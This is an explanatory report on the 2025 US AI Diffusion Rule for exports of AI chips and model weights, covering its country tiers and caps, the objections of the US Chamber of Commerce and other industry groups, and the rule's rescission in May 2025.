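# The US Chamber of Commerce and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule

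## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

The US Chamber of Commerce is a private business lobby with members across the American economy, and is not part of the government's Commerce Department. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department issued an export rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, that would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide. Business groups criticised its scope and timing. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

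The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls. In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to more countries, and to companies with a Chinese parent company, wherever they operated. Buyers in most other places could still order any number of chips.

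The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered that remaining trade. BIS had justified the earlier controls by arguing that Chinese military and intelligence services could do harm with even small numbers of chips. It was now concerned about large clusters, the thousands of linked chips needed to train the most capable AI models, in any country from which chips or finished models might leak to China.

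### The licence requirement and the three tiers

The rule would have required a licence from BIS to send an advanced AI chip to any buyer in any country, unless an exception applied. The requirement would also have applied to chips made in foreign factories that used US technology.

BIS defined "advanced" mainly by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

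MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because chipmakers count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. In practice, one can multiply the operations per second listed on a data sheet by the bit length.

The more powerful version of Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip that the think tank IFP dates to 2022, performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, more than three times the licence threshold of 4,800. The threshold was lower, at 1,600, for chips with enough computing power per square millimetre of silicon.

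How the rule treated an order then depended on the country. BIS based the rule on lists of countries, and lawyers and analysts called the resulting groups tiers.

The first tier held the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The White House said in a fact sheet that there would be "no restrictions" on chip sales to the 18, but the legal text set some conditions. To use the exemption, a buyer had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the first tier, or rent those companies computing power to train the most advanced models. A company with a parent outside the first tier could not use the exemption, even for a data centre in France.

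The third tier consisted of countries that Washington regarded as adversaries or serious risks. The law firm Perkins Coie's guide, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, plus Macau. BIS kept its strict existing rules for this tier, under which it would presume against any licence application.

Every other country fell into the middle tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts the number at approximately 120, though subtracting the other two tiers from the 193 United Nations members leaves about 150. Many were close partners of the United States, including Israel, Singapore, India and the NATO members Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Czech Republic. In the country table of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740*, the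 regulation on licence exceptions, Greece and the Czech Republic have the same favourable marks as Germany. BIS set two tests for the first tier: a government with measures against the diversion of technology, and an economy whose firms would use advanced AI to further shared security interests. It did not explain in the rule why particular allies had failed them.

### Caps, small orders and approved data centres

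Middle-tier buyers could get chips in several ways, each with its own limit.

BIS created an exception for small orders that let a buyer receive chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without a licence. The limit applied to each ultimate parent company, so a group could not increase its allowance by buying through subsidiaries. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor.

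Above that amount the exporter needed a licence, and the country cap applied. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for a country reached a combined total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. After that it would refuse. A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100 per cent if it gave the United States assurances about protecting the chips.

The rule allowed the largest quantities of chips to go to validated end users, data centre operators that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved in advance to receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. Their chips did not count against the country cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

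A company from any country outside the third tier could apply to become a *national* validated end user, but it needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Its limit in each country rose each quarter, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep such companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

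*Universal* validated end users had to come from the first tier, which in practice meant above all the big American cloud companies. One approval let them build anywhere outside the third tier, and their limits were shares of their own computing power:

- no more than 25% outside first-tier countries;
- no more than 7% in any single country outside the first tier;
- for US companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

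An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have placed up to 70,000 of them in any one middle-tier country, such as India, and up to 250,000 (25%) across all middle-tier countries. To reach the 250,000 limit, it would have had to spread the chips over at least four of those countries. It would also have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

Dividing the fixed limits by the H100's TPP of 15,832 turns them into chips:

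| Limit | TPP | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 |
| Country cap after a government agreement | up to 1.58 billion | about 99,800 |
| National validated end user, per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 319,900 |

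These match the White House's rounded figures of 1,700, 50,000, 100,000 and 320,000. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports an estimate of more than 15 million H100 equivalents worldwide by January 2026. A full country cap would have been about a third of one per cent of that.

### A buyer in Athens

Under the rule, a Greek cloud company with no foreign parent could have bought 1,500 H100s without a licence, because the order's 23.7 million TPP fell within the small-order exception. The company would have signed a statement that the purchase kept it under its yearly limit. The exporter would have notified BIS before shipping, since the order was above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s). The order would not have counted against Greece's cap.

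The company then orders 10,000 more chips, which total 158 million TPP, a fifth of everything Greece could receive under its cap in three years. The exporter applies for a licence and attaches a purchase order. If there is room under the cap, BIS presumes approval and issues a licence that generally lasts one year. If other buyers in Greece have already taken 45,000 chips, the full order no longer fits, and the company must wait for a government agreement or find another route. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pointed out that a buyer could not know whether any quota would remain when its deal closed. Buyers would probably have rushed to apply early to hold a place.

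Finally the company decides to build up to 75,000 H100s, half as many again as the whole national cap. It applies to become a national validated end user. On the rule's schedule it could have reached that number in the third quarter of 2025, but the conditions were heavy:

- It would have to give BIS a list of current and potential customers, and show that it could verify that the chips had not left Greece, for instance from the time signals took to reach nearby servers.
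- It would have to rid its supply chain of advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies.
- Its data centres would have to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, with no windows in the server core and either round-the-clock guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- It would have to vet staff for past work with Chinese state bodies and report its chip holdings twice a year.

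The text is unclear on whether the Greek government also had to sign something. One passage made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of approval, while another provided only that officials "may" seek assurances first.

An American rival with universal status could have built a data center nearby under its single existing approval, after giving BIS 180 days' notice of the new site. A customer in a middle-tier country that needed computing power quickly would often have found it easier to rent from an American cloud company.

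### The control on model weights

The rule also placed export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *The Parting Blow*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, called these the first export controls on AI models. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and more easily remove the safeguards its developer built in. A thief can also copy the weights and send them anywhere instantly, so BIS treated a single leak as practically irreversible.

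BIS used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's capability and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer needed a licence to send the unpublished weights of a model above that threshold to any country. First-tier companies had an exception, which also covered their middle-tier facilities if those met the security standards. BIS would presume that licences for companies from elsewhere should be refused. The rule also covered models trained abroad on chips under US control. If a French developer had trained such a model on those chips, it would have needed a licence to send the weights to the Athens company, and BIS would probably have denied it.

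The rule exempted published weights because BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. Customers outside the third tier could have kept using the most advanced models over the internet, through an app or a programming interface, because this would not transfer the weights.

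A country that put its whole chip cap into one cluster could have trained a model above the weights threshold. At their theoretical peak, 49,900 H100s would perform 10^26 8-bit operations in about 12 days, or in five weeks at a third of that speed. The cap would still have kept the country from matching the much larger clusters that leading developers were planning. The rule directly barred validated end users from training a model above the threshold outside the first tier without permission from BIS.

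### Stated aims and dates

The administration wanted to stop smuggling through third countries. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in places that required no licence. A worldwide licence requirement would at least have let BIS see who was buying chips, and where. It is doubtful that this would have worked well. CSIS noted that BIS would rely heavily on buyers' own statements to police the small-order exception, and that sellers generally cannot see whether a customer passes its chips on. Thirty unrelated front companies could each have bought 1,699 H100s in one year without applying for a licence, and together they would have exceeded a whole country's cap.

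The rule was also meant to keep frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time, on American and allied soil. Harithas (2025) explained in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that data centres tend to be built where power is cheap, building obstacles are few and subsidies are generous, and that Washington cannot always rely on the governments of those places. The 50%, 25% and 7% limits directly addressed that concern. The White House spoke of "keeping frontier training at home", but it also wanted the rest of the world to keep building its AI with American technology.

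The third aim was to raise security standards. The rule encouraged this by letting operators that accepted guards, audits and staff checks at a data centre buy several times more chips than the whole host country could buy without them.

BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025, and it took effect the same day. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 15 January. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the main security standards for data centres. The public also had until 15 May to comment.

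This order of events was possible because BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes legal effect at once, with public comments considered afterwards. Under the usual notice-and-comment procedure, an agency publishes a proposal and considers public comments before the rule takes effect. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export controls from that procedure. The Federal Register entry (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) shows that the official docket had received 67 comments by mid-May. BIS had by then told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

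## What the Chamber and other business groups objected to

Three months before BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the Chamber objected to part of another BIS plan for AI. In September 2024, BIS had proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on the advanced AI models and large computing clusters they were developing. Writing for the Chamber's technology policy arm on 11 October, Michael Richards told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024).

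BIS had estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, across at most fifteen companies. The Chamber calculated this as 333 hours per company, which is about 83 hours per quarterly report. After surveying its members, it believed the true figure was higher, but it offered no estimate of its own. It reasoned that each report would need people who ran the computing hardware, built and tested the models, forecast customer demand and gave legal advice.

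The Chamber also wanted clearer instructions, though it did not ask BIS to abandon the proposal. It asked, for example, whether a company would have to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. It encouraged BIS to meet the affected companies once such details were clearer. Because the reports would contain sensitive information, it asked BIS to keep them confidential and exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which the public can request government records.

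This letter is weak evidence of the Chamber's views on chip exports, because the proposal would have created paperwork for a handful of AI developers without limiting what anyone could sell or to whom.

### The Chamber's position in January 2025

The Chamber appears to have published no letter or statement about the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and there is no sign that it asked the government to withdraw, delay or re-propose it. Its website lists more than 40 items for that month, including one on an AI bill in New Mexico, but no title refers to the rule. No title from December 2024 does either, though the press was already reporting the plan. These lists would not show private approaches to officials or unpublicised comments to BIS.

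On 16 January, three days after BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule, the Chamber named three late Biden administration rules that it wanted Congress to overturn under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent federal rules. *Regulatory Relief Among the U.S. Chamber's Top 2025 Priorities* (2025) listed rules on merger filings, automatic subscription renewals, and medical debt in credit reports, but not the AI Diffusion Rule. The Chamber described these as the first of a series of recommendations, so the omission does not show that it approved of the chip rule, but it does suggest that the rule was not among its most urgent concerns.

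In *CTEC 2025 Technology Priorities*, published on 29 January 2025, the Chamber asked Congress to avoid top-down AI regulation and urged agencies not to stretch national security laws to cover domestic policy. It also wanted the government to remove unnecessary regulatory obstacles to America's supply of semiconductors. These requests concern domestic policy and chip supply at home, not BIS's export controls on chips, which the document does not mention.

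The Chamber's U.S.-India Business Council had a more direct reason to raise the rule, since India was in the middle tier. *USIBC Recommendations for the new U.S. Administration* (2025) included joint AI research and, in a passage on defence co-operation, simpler export controls, but it did not mention the chip caps. In December 2025, the Chamber called for "a balanced regime" in its *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025) without mentioning the rule.

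### The coalition letters and the January statements

Technology, trade and manufacturing associations led the public opposition. They sent the White House two joint letters, and the Chamber signed neither.

| | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 20 December 2024 | 13 January 2025 |
| Recipients | Jeffrey Zients, White House chief of staff, and Jake Sullivan, national security adviser | President Biden |
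| Signatories | Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA); Information Technology Industry Council (ITI); TechNet; Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA); Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | ITI; SIA; SEMI; National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC); National Association of Manufacturers (NAM); Semiconductor Technology Leadership Council (STLC) |
| Request | Reconsider the planned controls and work with industry | Stop publishing last-minute rules developed outside the standard process and without consulting industry |

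The five associations wrote the December letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), before BIS released the rule, based on reports of what it would contain. One of their objections did not apply to the published version. They warned that to comply with the caps, exporters would have to add up chip sales worldwide, including their foreign competitors' sales. Under the published rule, BIS would have counted the chips it licensed for each country, and buyers of small orders would have certified their own totals.

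ITI also wrote to Raimondo on its own in early January. Its members included Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, according to the Reuters report *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access* (2025). ITI's request was more specific than those in the joint letters. It asked the government to issue any such rule as a proposal, so that the public could comment before it took effect, as Fox Business reported in *Biden White House announces 'final rule' on AI chip exports*. ITI's president, Jason Oxman, understood that the rule would restrict chips regardless of cluster size, but BIS exempted small orders.

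Some of ITI's members stood to gain from parts of the rule. *Tech trade bodies caution Biden against implementing AI chip gatekeeping rule*, in Data Center Dynamics, described the plan as making American technology giants the world's gatekeepers for AI chips, because approved companies could offer AI services abroad without a licence for each shipment. ITI's opposition therefore cannot be explained only as a defence of companies that the rule would have shut out. But the same cloud companies would also have faced new limits on how much of their computing power they could place abroad.

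The second joint letter, NFTC's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), went to Biden on the day BIS released the rule. The six groups asked him to stop officials from publishing more rules of this kind, but did not explicitly ask him to withdraw this one. They expected another rule within days on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used with AI chips. BIS still issued another chip rule, on the checks companies must make before exporting. It took effect on 16 January, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025).

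Companies and associations also issued statements on 13 January. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret", and accused the administration of trying to rig the market. Nvidia sold chips covered by the rule, so it had an obvious interest in the outcome. John Neuffer, the head of SIA, complained in the *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025) that officials were rushing out a major policy change without meaningful input from industry. CCIA (2025) pointed out that the rule would also make it harder for American firms to equip their own data centres abroad.

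Other groups were milder. Linda Moore of TechNet accepted that export controls could help keep critical technology from adversaries, but thought this rule would weaken America's position. Jeannette Chu of NFTC said its members supported action on the security concerns behind the rule, but she complained that BIS seemed to have bypassed the standard procedure.

### The objection to the rule's scope

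The groups thought it self-defeating to restrict sales to friendly countries to keep chips from China. Fox Business noted that Mexico, Portugal, Israel and Switzerland, among others, could face limits. In the December letter, the associations predicted that countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East would conclude that Washington was holding back their technology. Those countries might then turn to other suppliers, including companies linked to the Chinese state.

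Some analysts outside the industry shared this worry. *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, predicted that the rule would lower demand for American-designed chips and give other countries more reason to build computing systems without them. Harithas expected middle-tier countries to move away from American technology gradually, without an open break. He also thought the rule's exemption for published model weights was a loophole that could help China, because it would give capped countries a reason to favour open models, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were presenting themselves as the patrons of open AI.

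The sales American companies would have lost at first depended on how many advanced chips China could make and spare for export. The associations estimated neither quantity in their letters. If Chinese suppliers could not fill the gap, a buyer limited by a cap would have had to wait for a licence, rent from an American cloud company or do without. The longer-term argument from Brookings and Harithas depends less on Chinese production in 2025, because a government that regards American supply as unreliable may start to invest in alternatives long before they perform well.

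Supporters of the rule replied that controls on China alone were failing. On 2 January, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which focuses on competition with China, wrote to Raimondo supporting a global system. The committee argued that China was accessing American AI chips through foreign subsidiaries and by renting computing power from data centres outside China. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI policy advocacy group, also pressed BIS for a strong rule. ARI's president, Brad Carson, warned that the Chinese Communist Party would exploit any loophole, as MacKenzie reported in *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework*.

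The risk of smuggling is a better reason to check buyers than to impose national caps. If chips sold in Portugal could end up in China, BIS had good reason to ask who was buying them, but less reason to refuse a Portuguese company that had passed its checks merely because others had used up the country's quota. A cap would have limited the damage if the checks failed, but it makes more sense as a way to pursue the administration's other aim of keeping the training of the most capable models in the United States and close allies. Sullivan told reporters that he did not want this industry to move offshore as chip and battery production had, since the United States was now spending hundreds of billions of dollars to bring such industries back.

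The associations' letters barely addressed the aim of keeping frontier training in a few trusted countries. They mostly treated the rule as a security measure that would backfire. Someone who thinks that aim is important could accept every prediction of lost sales and still support the caps. People concerned only about smuggling would probably prefer licences and inspections without caps.

The exemption for small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year, also countered the charge of overreach. It largely answers Oxman's complaint that the rule would obstruct sales of "basic computing systems", but it would not have helped a company planning a large data centre. Smugglers could also have exploited it. The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule, but in *Securing America's Compute Advantage* it asked BIS to lower the threshold so that officials would review more transactions.

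The December signatories doubted that BIS had the resources to run a worldwide system of licences and monitoring, and more reviews would have added to its work. Approving data centre operators in advance would have spared BIS some of that work, but it would have had to vet each operator first and then keep checking. Anthropic, a prominent supporter of the rule, also thought BIS needed more resources and wanted more money for enforcement, but opponents saw the shortage as a reason to reconsider the rule.

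### The objection to the timing

The second complaint was about how and when BIS made the rule. The agency had not published a draft for comment, and it released the final text a week before President Trump took office. In the January letter, the six associations called the rush to publish such rules an "unprecedented abandonment of time-honored regulatory norms".

Calling the process "unprecedented" was an exaggeration. Congress had exempted export controls from the usual notice-and-comment procedure in 2018, and the associations did not name a law that BIS had broken. They themselves pointed out that BIS had put another semiconductor rule into immediate effect in December while still taking comments on it. The Trump administration used the same procedure in November 2026 for an interim final rule on chip sales to overseas data centres, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place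 new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2024 Regulatory Year in Review* noted that outgoing administrations often rush out rules before a handover, and found a noticeable rise in significant rules in December 2024.

The associations had a better case that consultation would have improved the rule. In September 2024, BIS had followed the ordinary procedure for a reporting proposal issued under a different law. The Chamber had a month to respond and raised practical questions, such as whether companies must report the same cluster repeatedly. The AI Diffusion Rule was much more complicated, and companies that expected to apply for validated end user status might well have noticed in a draft that its passage on government assurances was unclear.

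In December the associations had also objected to the administration classing the rule as not economically significant. They compared the value of the AI industry with the $200 million threshold for a significant rule. That comparison was loose, because the threshold refers to a rule's yearly effect on the economy. Still, a rule that put limits on chip sales to about 150 countries could plausibly have had an effect that large.

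BIS gave the public 120 days to comment after publication, four times as long as the Chamber had for the reporting proposal. But companies had to start complying on the day the comment period ended, as Faegre Drinker noted in *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), so BIS could not have considered the last comments before then. Companies would have had to prepare for requirements that might still change.

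A longer process would also have had a drawback, because buyers who know a restriction is coming can stock up. Anthropic wrote in spring 2025 that Chinese firms had been stockpiling aggressively ahead of the May date. Those firms would probably have had more time to stockpile if BIS had published a proposal and taken comments before issuing a binding rule.

Reporters asked Sullivan whether the administration had consulted Trump's team. He cited a "critical time window" and said the United States was only six to 18 months ahead of China in AI. If the matter was too urgent to leave to Trump's administration, it is odd that the rule required little of companies before the compliance date four months later, 115 days into his term.

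The delay left the final decision to Trump's officials. In February, the law firm WilmerHale wrote in *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025) that the new administration could modify the last-minute export rules or leave them as they were. The associations had complained about this arrangement in January because people who had no part in writing the rules would have to deal with any mistakes.

The choice of procedure still mattered, because it determined what would happen if the new administration did nothing. Under the interim final rule, companies would have had to comply from 15 May. If BIS had issued a proposal, as ITI asked, no new restrictions would have applied until Trump's officials chose to finish the process.

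## How the rule came to be rescinded in May 2025

In the two months before the AI Diffusion Rule's compliance date of 15 May 2025, the Chamber sent Trump administration officials comments on AI policy and deregulation, both broader subjects than the rule. Other groups did most of the visible lobbying over the rule.

### The Chamber's spring filings

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent a letter on 14 March in response to a government request for suggestions for an AI Action Plan. In the introduction, it agreed with the aims of Trump's January executive order on AI and quoted Vice President Vance on the danger of overregulation, but did not mention the rule or export controls. According to *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, a summary of the responses by the policy institute American Action Forum, the Chamber discussed export controls elsewhere. Like Google, it wanted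 balanced controls that kept US businesses competitive, and a modernised BIS with enough resources to prevent smuggling.

American Action Forum did not report any request from the Chamber about the AI Diffusion Rule itself. Critics of the rule such as TechNet and supporters such as Anthropic both asked for a stronger BIS, so wanting one does not show which side the Chamber was on.

On 8 May, a day after the plan to withdraw the rule became public, Jordan Crenshaw of the Chamber's technology policy arm issued a statement responding to Senator Ted Cruz's remarks at a hearing on AI (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). Crenshaw agreed with Cruz in rejecting "heavy-handed regulation" and called for a national policy instead of a patchwork of state rules. He did not mention the rule or export controls, though the rule's withdrawal would have been an obvious example to welcome.

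Four days later the Chamber answered a White House budget office request for ideas on deregulation. Marty Durbin, its senior vice president for policy, covered subjects from drone flights to telephone consumer law, and asked officials to revise a planned rule on reporting cyber incidents. On AI, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) encouraged the administration to consider semiconductors, computing capacity, regulation and the workforce together. Durbin did not mention the AI Diffusion Rule or export controls. The Chamber may have thought the matter settled by then, since BIS announced the rescission the next day.

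### The campaign against the rule

TechNet, which had signed the December coalition letter, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 20 March. Its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) asked him to review and improve the rule, not to withdraw it. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, argued that middle-tier countries such as Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had the money and the motive to build computing systems without American technology. She wanted Washington to offer them more chips in return for security agreements.

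Moore also listed parts of the rule worth keeping, including the exemption for first-tier countries, the flexibility on small purchases and a new exception for companies that make or develop chips. She repeated the December complaint about adding up foreign competitors' sales, though it did not apply to the published rule.

SIA, the chipmakers' association, filed its comments on 15 April, a month early, to give officials time to act before the compliance date. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked for "a significant rethink" and raised several practical problems that the January letters had not:

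- Every middle-tier country had the same cap, so India could buy no more under it than Luxembourg.
- Companies would have had an incentive to apply for more chips than they needed, partly to block competitors.
- A replacement for a failed chip could have counted against the cap as if it were an additional chip.
- Under a separate BIS rule on chip factories, officials could have counted the same computing power again each time an unfinished chip crossed a border. In SIA's hypothetical example, 0.9 million TPP of real capacity became 2.7 million TPP on paper.

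SIA also expected the small-order exception to shrink in practice. The TPP of some members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years, while the limit stayed at 26.9 million. A buyer could have ordered 1,699 H100s a year, but only about 425 chips that were four times as powerful. Those 425 chips would have had the same total computing power, however, so the fixed limit would have been a problem only if ordinary customers' needs grew as quickly as the chips improved.

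SIA overstated at least one figure when it said that more than twenty NATO allies were in the middle tier. Twelve of the 31 allies were in the first tier, which leaves 19. SIA's larger point still holds, because BIS had not explained why it trusted those 19 less. SIA proposed using the country groups already in the export regulations.

Seven Republican senators went further than either association. Led by Pete Ricketts, they wrote to Lutnick urging him to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before 15 May, according to Senator Roger Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). They sent the letter on Friday 11 April and made it public the following Monday, as Deccan Herald's *US Republican senators ask Trump administration to reject Biden's AI chip rule* (2025) shows. They mainly argued that buyers subject to the caps would turn to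 China, as business groups had argued since December. They also objected to Israel's place in the middle tier.

On 30 April, House Republicans McCormick (2025) and Scott Franklin asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule or change its basic structure. They complained that it limited American sales "regardless of cluster size or use case". Two weeks earlier, SIA had objected that the controls applied "regardless of use case or cluster size". The near-identical wording suggests that industry's arguments had reached Congress, though it does not show who first supplied the phrase.

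### The case for keeping controls

The most detailed defence of the rule came from Anthropic, an AI developer that buys large amounts of computing power. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed on 29 April, asked the administration to keep and strengthen the rule, and to leave it in force while making any changes. Anthropic expected AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel laureates as early as late 2026 or 2027, so it thought even a short pause could be harmful.

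Anthropic addressed where data centres would be built, which the business letters had mostly not discussed. It argued that advanced chips and electrical grid equipment were so scarce that the United States and foreign countries could not both build everything they wanted in the next few years. Foreign governments were offering subsidies and energy to attract American companies. Without limits on chips abroad, Anthropic expected the United States to lose the data centre industry as it had lost solar panels and batteries. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in such limits, which would probably have left more chips for American AI developers.

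Anthropic's evidence on smuggling was uneven. In one case, 53,000 banned chips went to China through a South Korean company, but they were worth $12 million, or about $226 each. Anthropic priced an order of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or roughly $23,500 per chip. The South Korean case therefore shows that companies used third countries to evade controls, but not that they moved many top AI chips. A $390 million fraud case in Singapore over servers with Nvidia chips is more relevant, because the sum is large enough to pay for a major AI cluster.

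Anthropic accepted some criticism of the tiers. It suggested letting countries with good security move up a tier and obtain more chips, and asked for agreements with the governments of countries where the risk of smuggling was high. TechNet had also proposed such agreements, but as a way to loosen the caps.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, defended controls on computing power but did not ask the administration to keep the AI Diffusion Rule. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* offered advice for a "strong, streamlined successor". IAPS wanted importing countries, including allies, to uphold American controls or face strict import limits. It also recommended technology that lets officials verify a chip's location, and protection for important AI models stored abroad. It warned that broad or complex rules could obstruct legitimate trade,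 as the rule's opponents had argued.

### The announcement of May 2025

The plan to rescind the rule became public on 7 May. Senator Pete Ricketts (2025) welcomed the plan the same day and offered to work on a replacement. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

The formal announcement followed on 13 May. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the new requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule.

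The May 2025 announcement did not yet repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalise the rescission and issue a replacement later. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes the Commerce Department as having "initiated" a rescission.

BIS issued three pieces of guidance with the announcement. The first warned companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including certain Huawei Ascend models. The second warned of possible consequences if they let American chips train or run Chinese AI models, and the third advised them on how to detect attempts to divert chips. Kharon, a sanctions and trade risk research company, interpreted the guidance as a narrower effort aimed at China's access. The administration was giving up caps on friendly countries, but it still expected sellers to check where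 their chips went.

### How much business pressure explains

The Commerce Department's reasons for rescinding the rule closely resemble the arguments businesses had made against it. SIA had criticised the rule as complex and burdensome, and TechNet had urged the government to cooperate with more countries than the 18 in the first tier. But in its release the department did not complain about the lack of consultation or the rule's timing, which had been a main theme of the January letters. It also did not repeat the prediction that capped countries would buy from China, though its guidance on Huawei chips addressed Chinese competition.

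The similarity is weaker evidence of influence than it first appears, because lobbyists were partly repeating the administration's own reasons. Trump had signed an executive order against barriers to American AI on 23 January, three days after taking office. In its April comments, SIA quoted the White House's summary of that order, including the phrase "unnecessarily burdensome requirements", and argued that the rule conflicted with the order. Kessler's statement was also partly partisan. He rejected what he called the Biden administration's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies".

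American partners and allies protested the AI Diffusion Rule, as did industry, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's account of the rule's later replacement. Commerce may have learned about the diplomatic damage directly from those governments.

Trump also toured the Gulf in the week of the announcement, and his administration later licensed several billion dollars' worth of advanced chips for the UAE, according to Winston & Strawn's *US Asks for Input to Shape Global AI Strategy*. The rule capped the UAE at 49,900 H100s, worth about $1.2 billion at Anthropic's figure of $23,500 each, or twice as many with a security agreement. The deals would probably have exceeded the cap unless approved data centre operators had bought many of the chips.

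The caps would also have made bargaining harder. Withdrawing the rule removed a fixed formula and left Washington free to negotiate each large sale, though the UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licences for advanced chips, as they had since 2023. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) connected the export deals in the July plan with those from Trump's trip, and expected similar security conditions. American chipmakers also wanted these sales, so the deals fit both explanations.

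The Trump administration did not always do what chip companies wanted. In April it restricted sales of the H20 chip to China. According to Anthropic, Chinese customers had placed $16 billion in orders for the chip. The administration later gave two American chip designers licenses to sell to China in return for 15% of the revenue, Winston & Strawn noted. In both decisions, officials seem to have wanted control over individual sales more than open markets.

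Business pressure probably contributed to the rescission. The associations gave officials detailed objections, and the senators gave them political support for withdrawing the rule before the deadline. But the administration might well have withdrawn it without the spring letters, because it already disliked its predecessor's AI policy and wanted chip deals that the caps would have obstructed. TechNet had asked officials to keep and improve parts of the rule, so the decision to announce a complete rescission seems closer to what the administration or the senators wanted.

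### Eighteen months without a formal repeal

The rule stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. The July 2025 AI Action Plan did not change its legal status, as Baker McKenzie's *What the New White House AI Action Plan and Executive Order* pointed out. In that plan, the White House did ask Commerce to explore location checks on advanced chips, an idea IAPS had recommended in its comment.

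On 31 July, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Mike Rounds asked the administration to bring back the parts of the rule that discouraged American companies from moving critical AI infrastructure abroad and those meant to prevent misuse of exported technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

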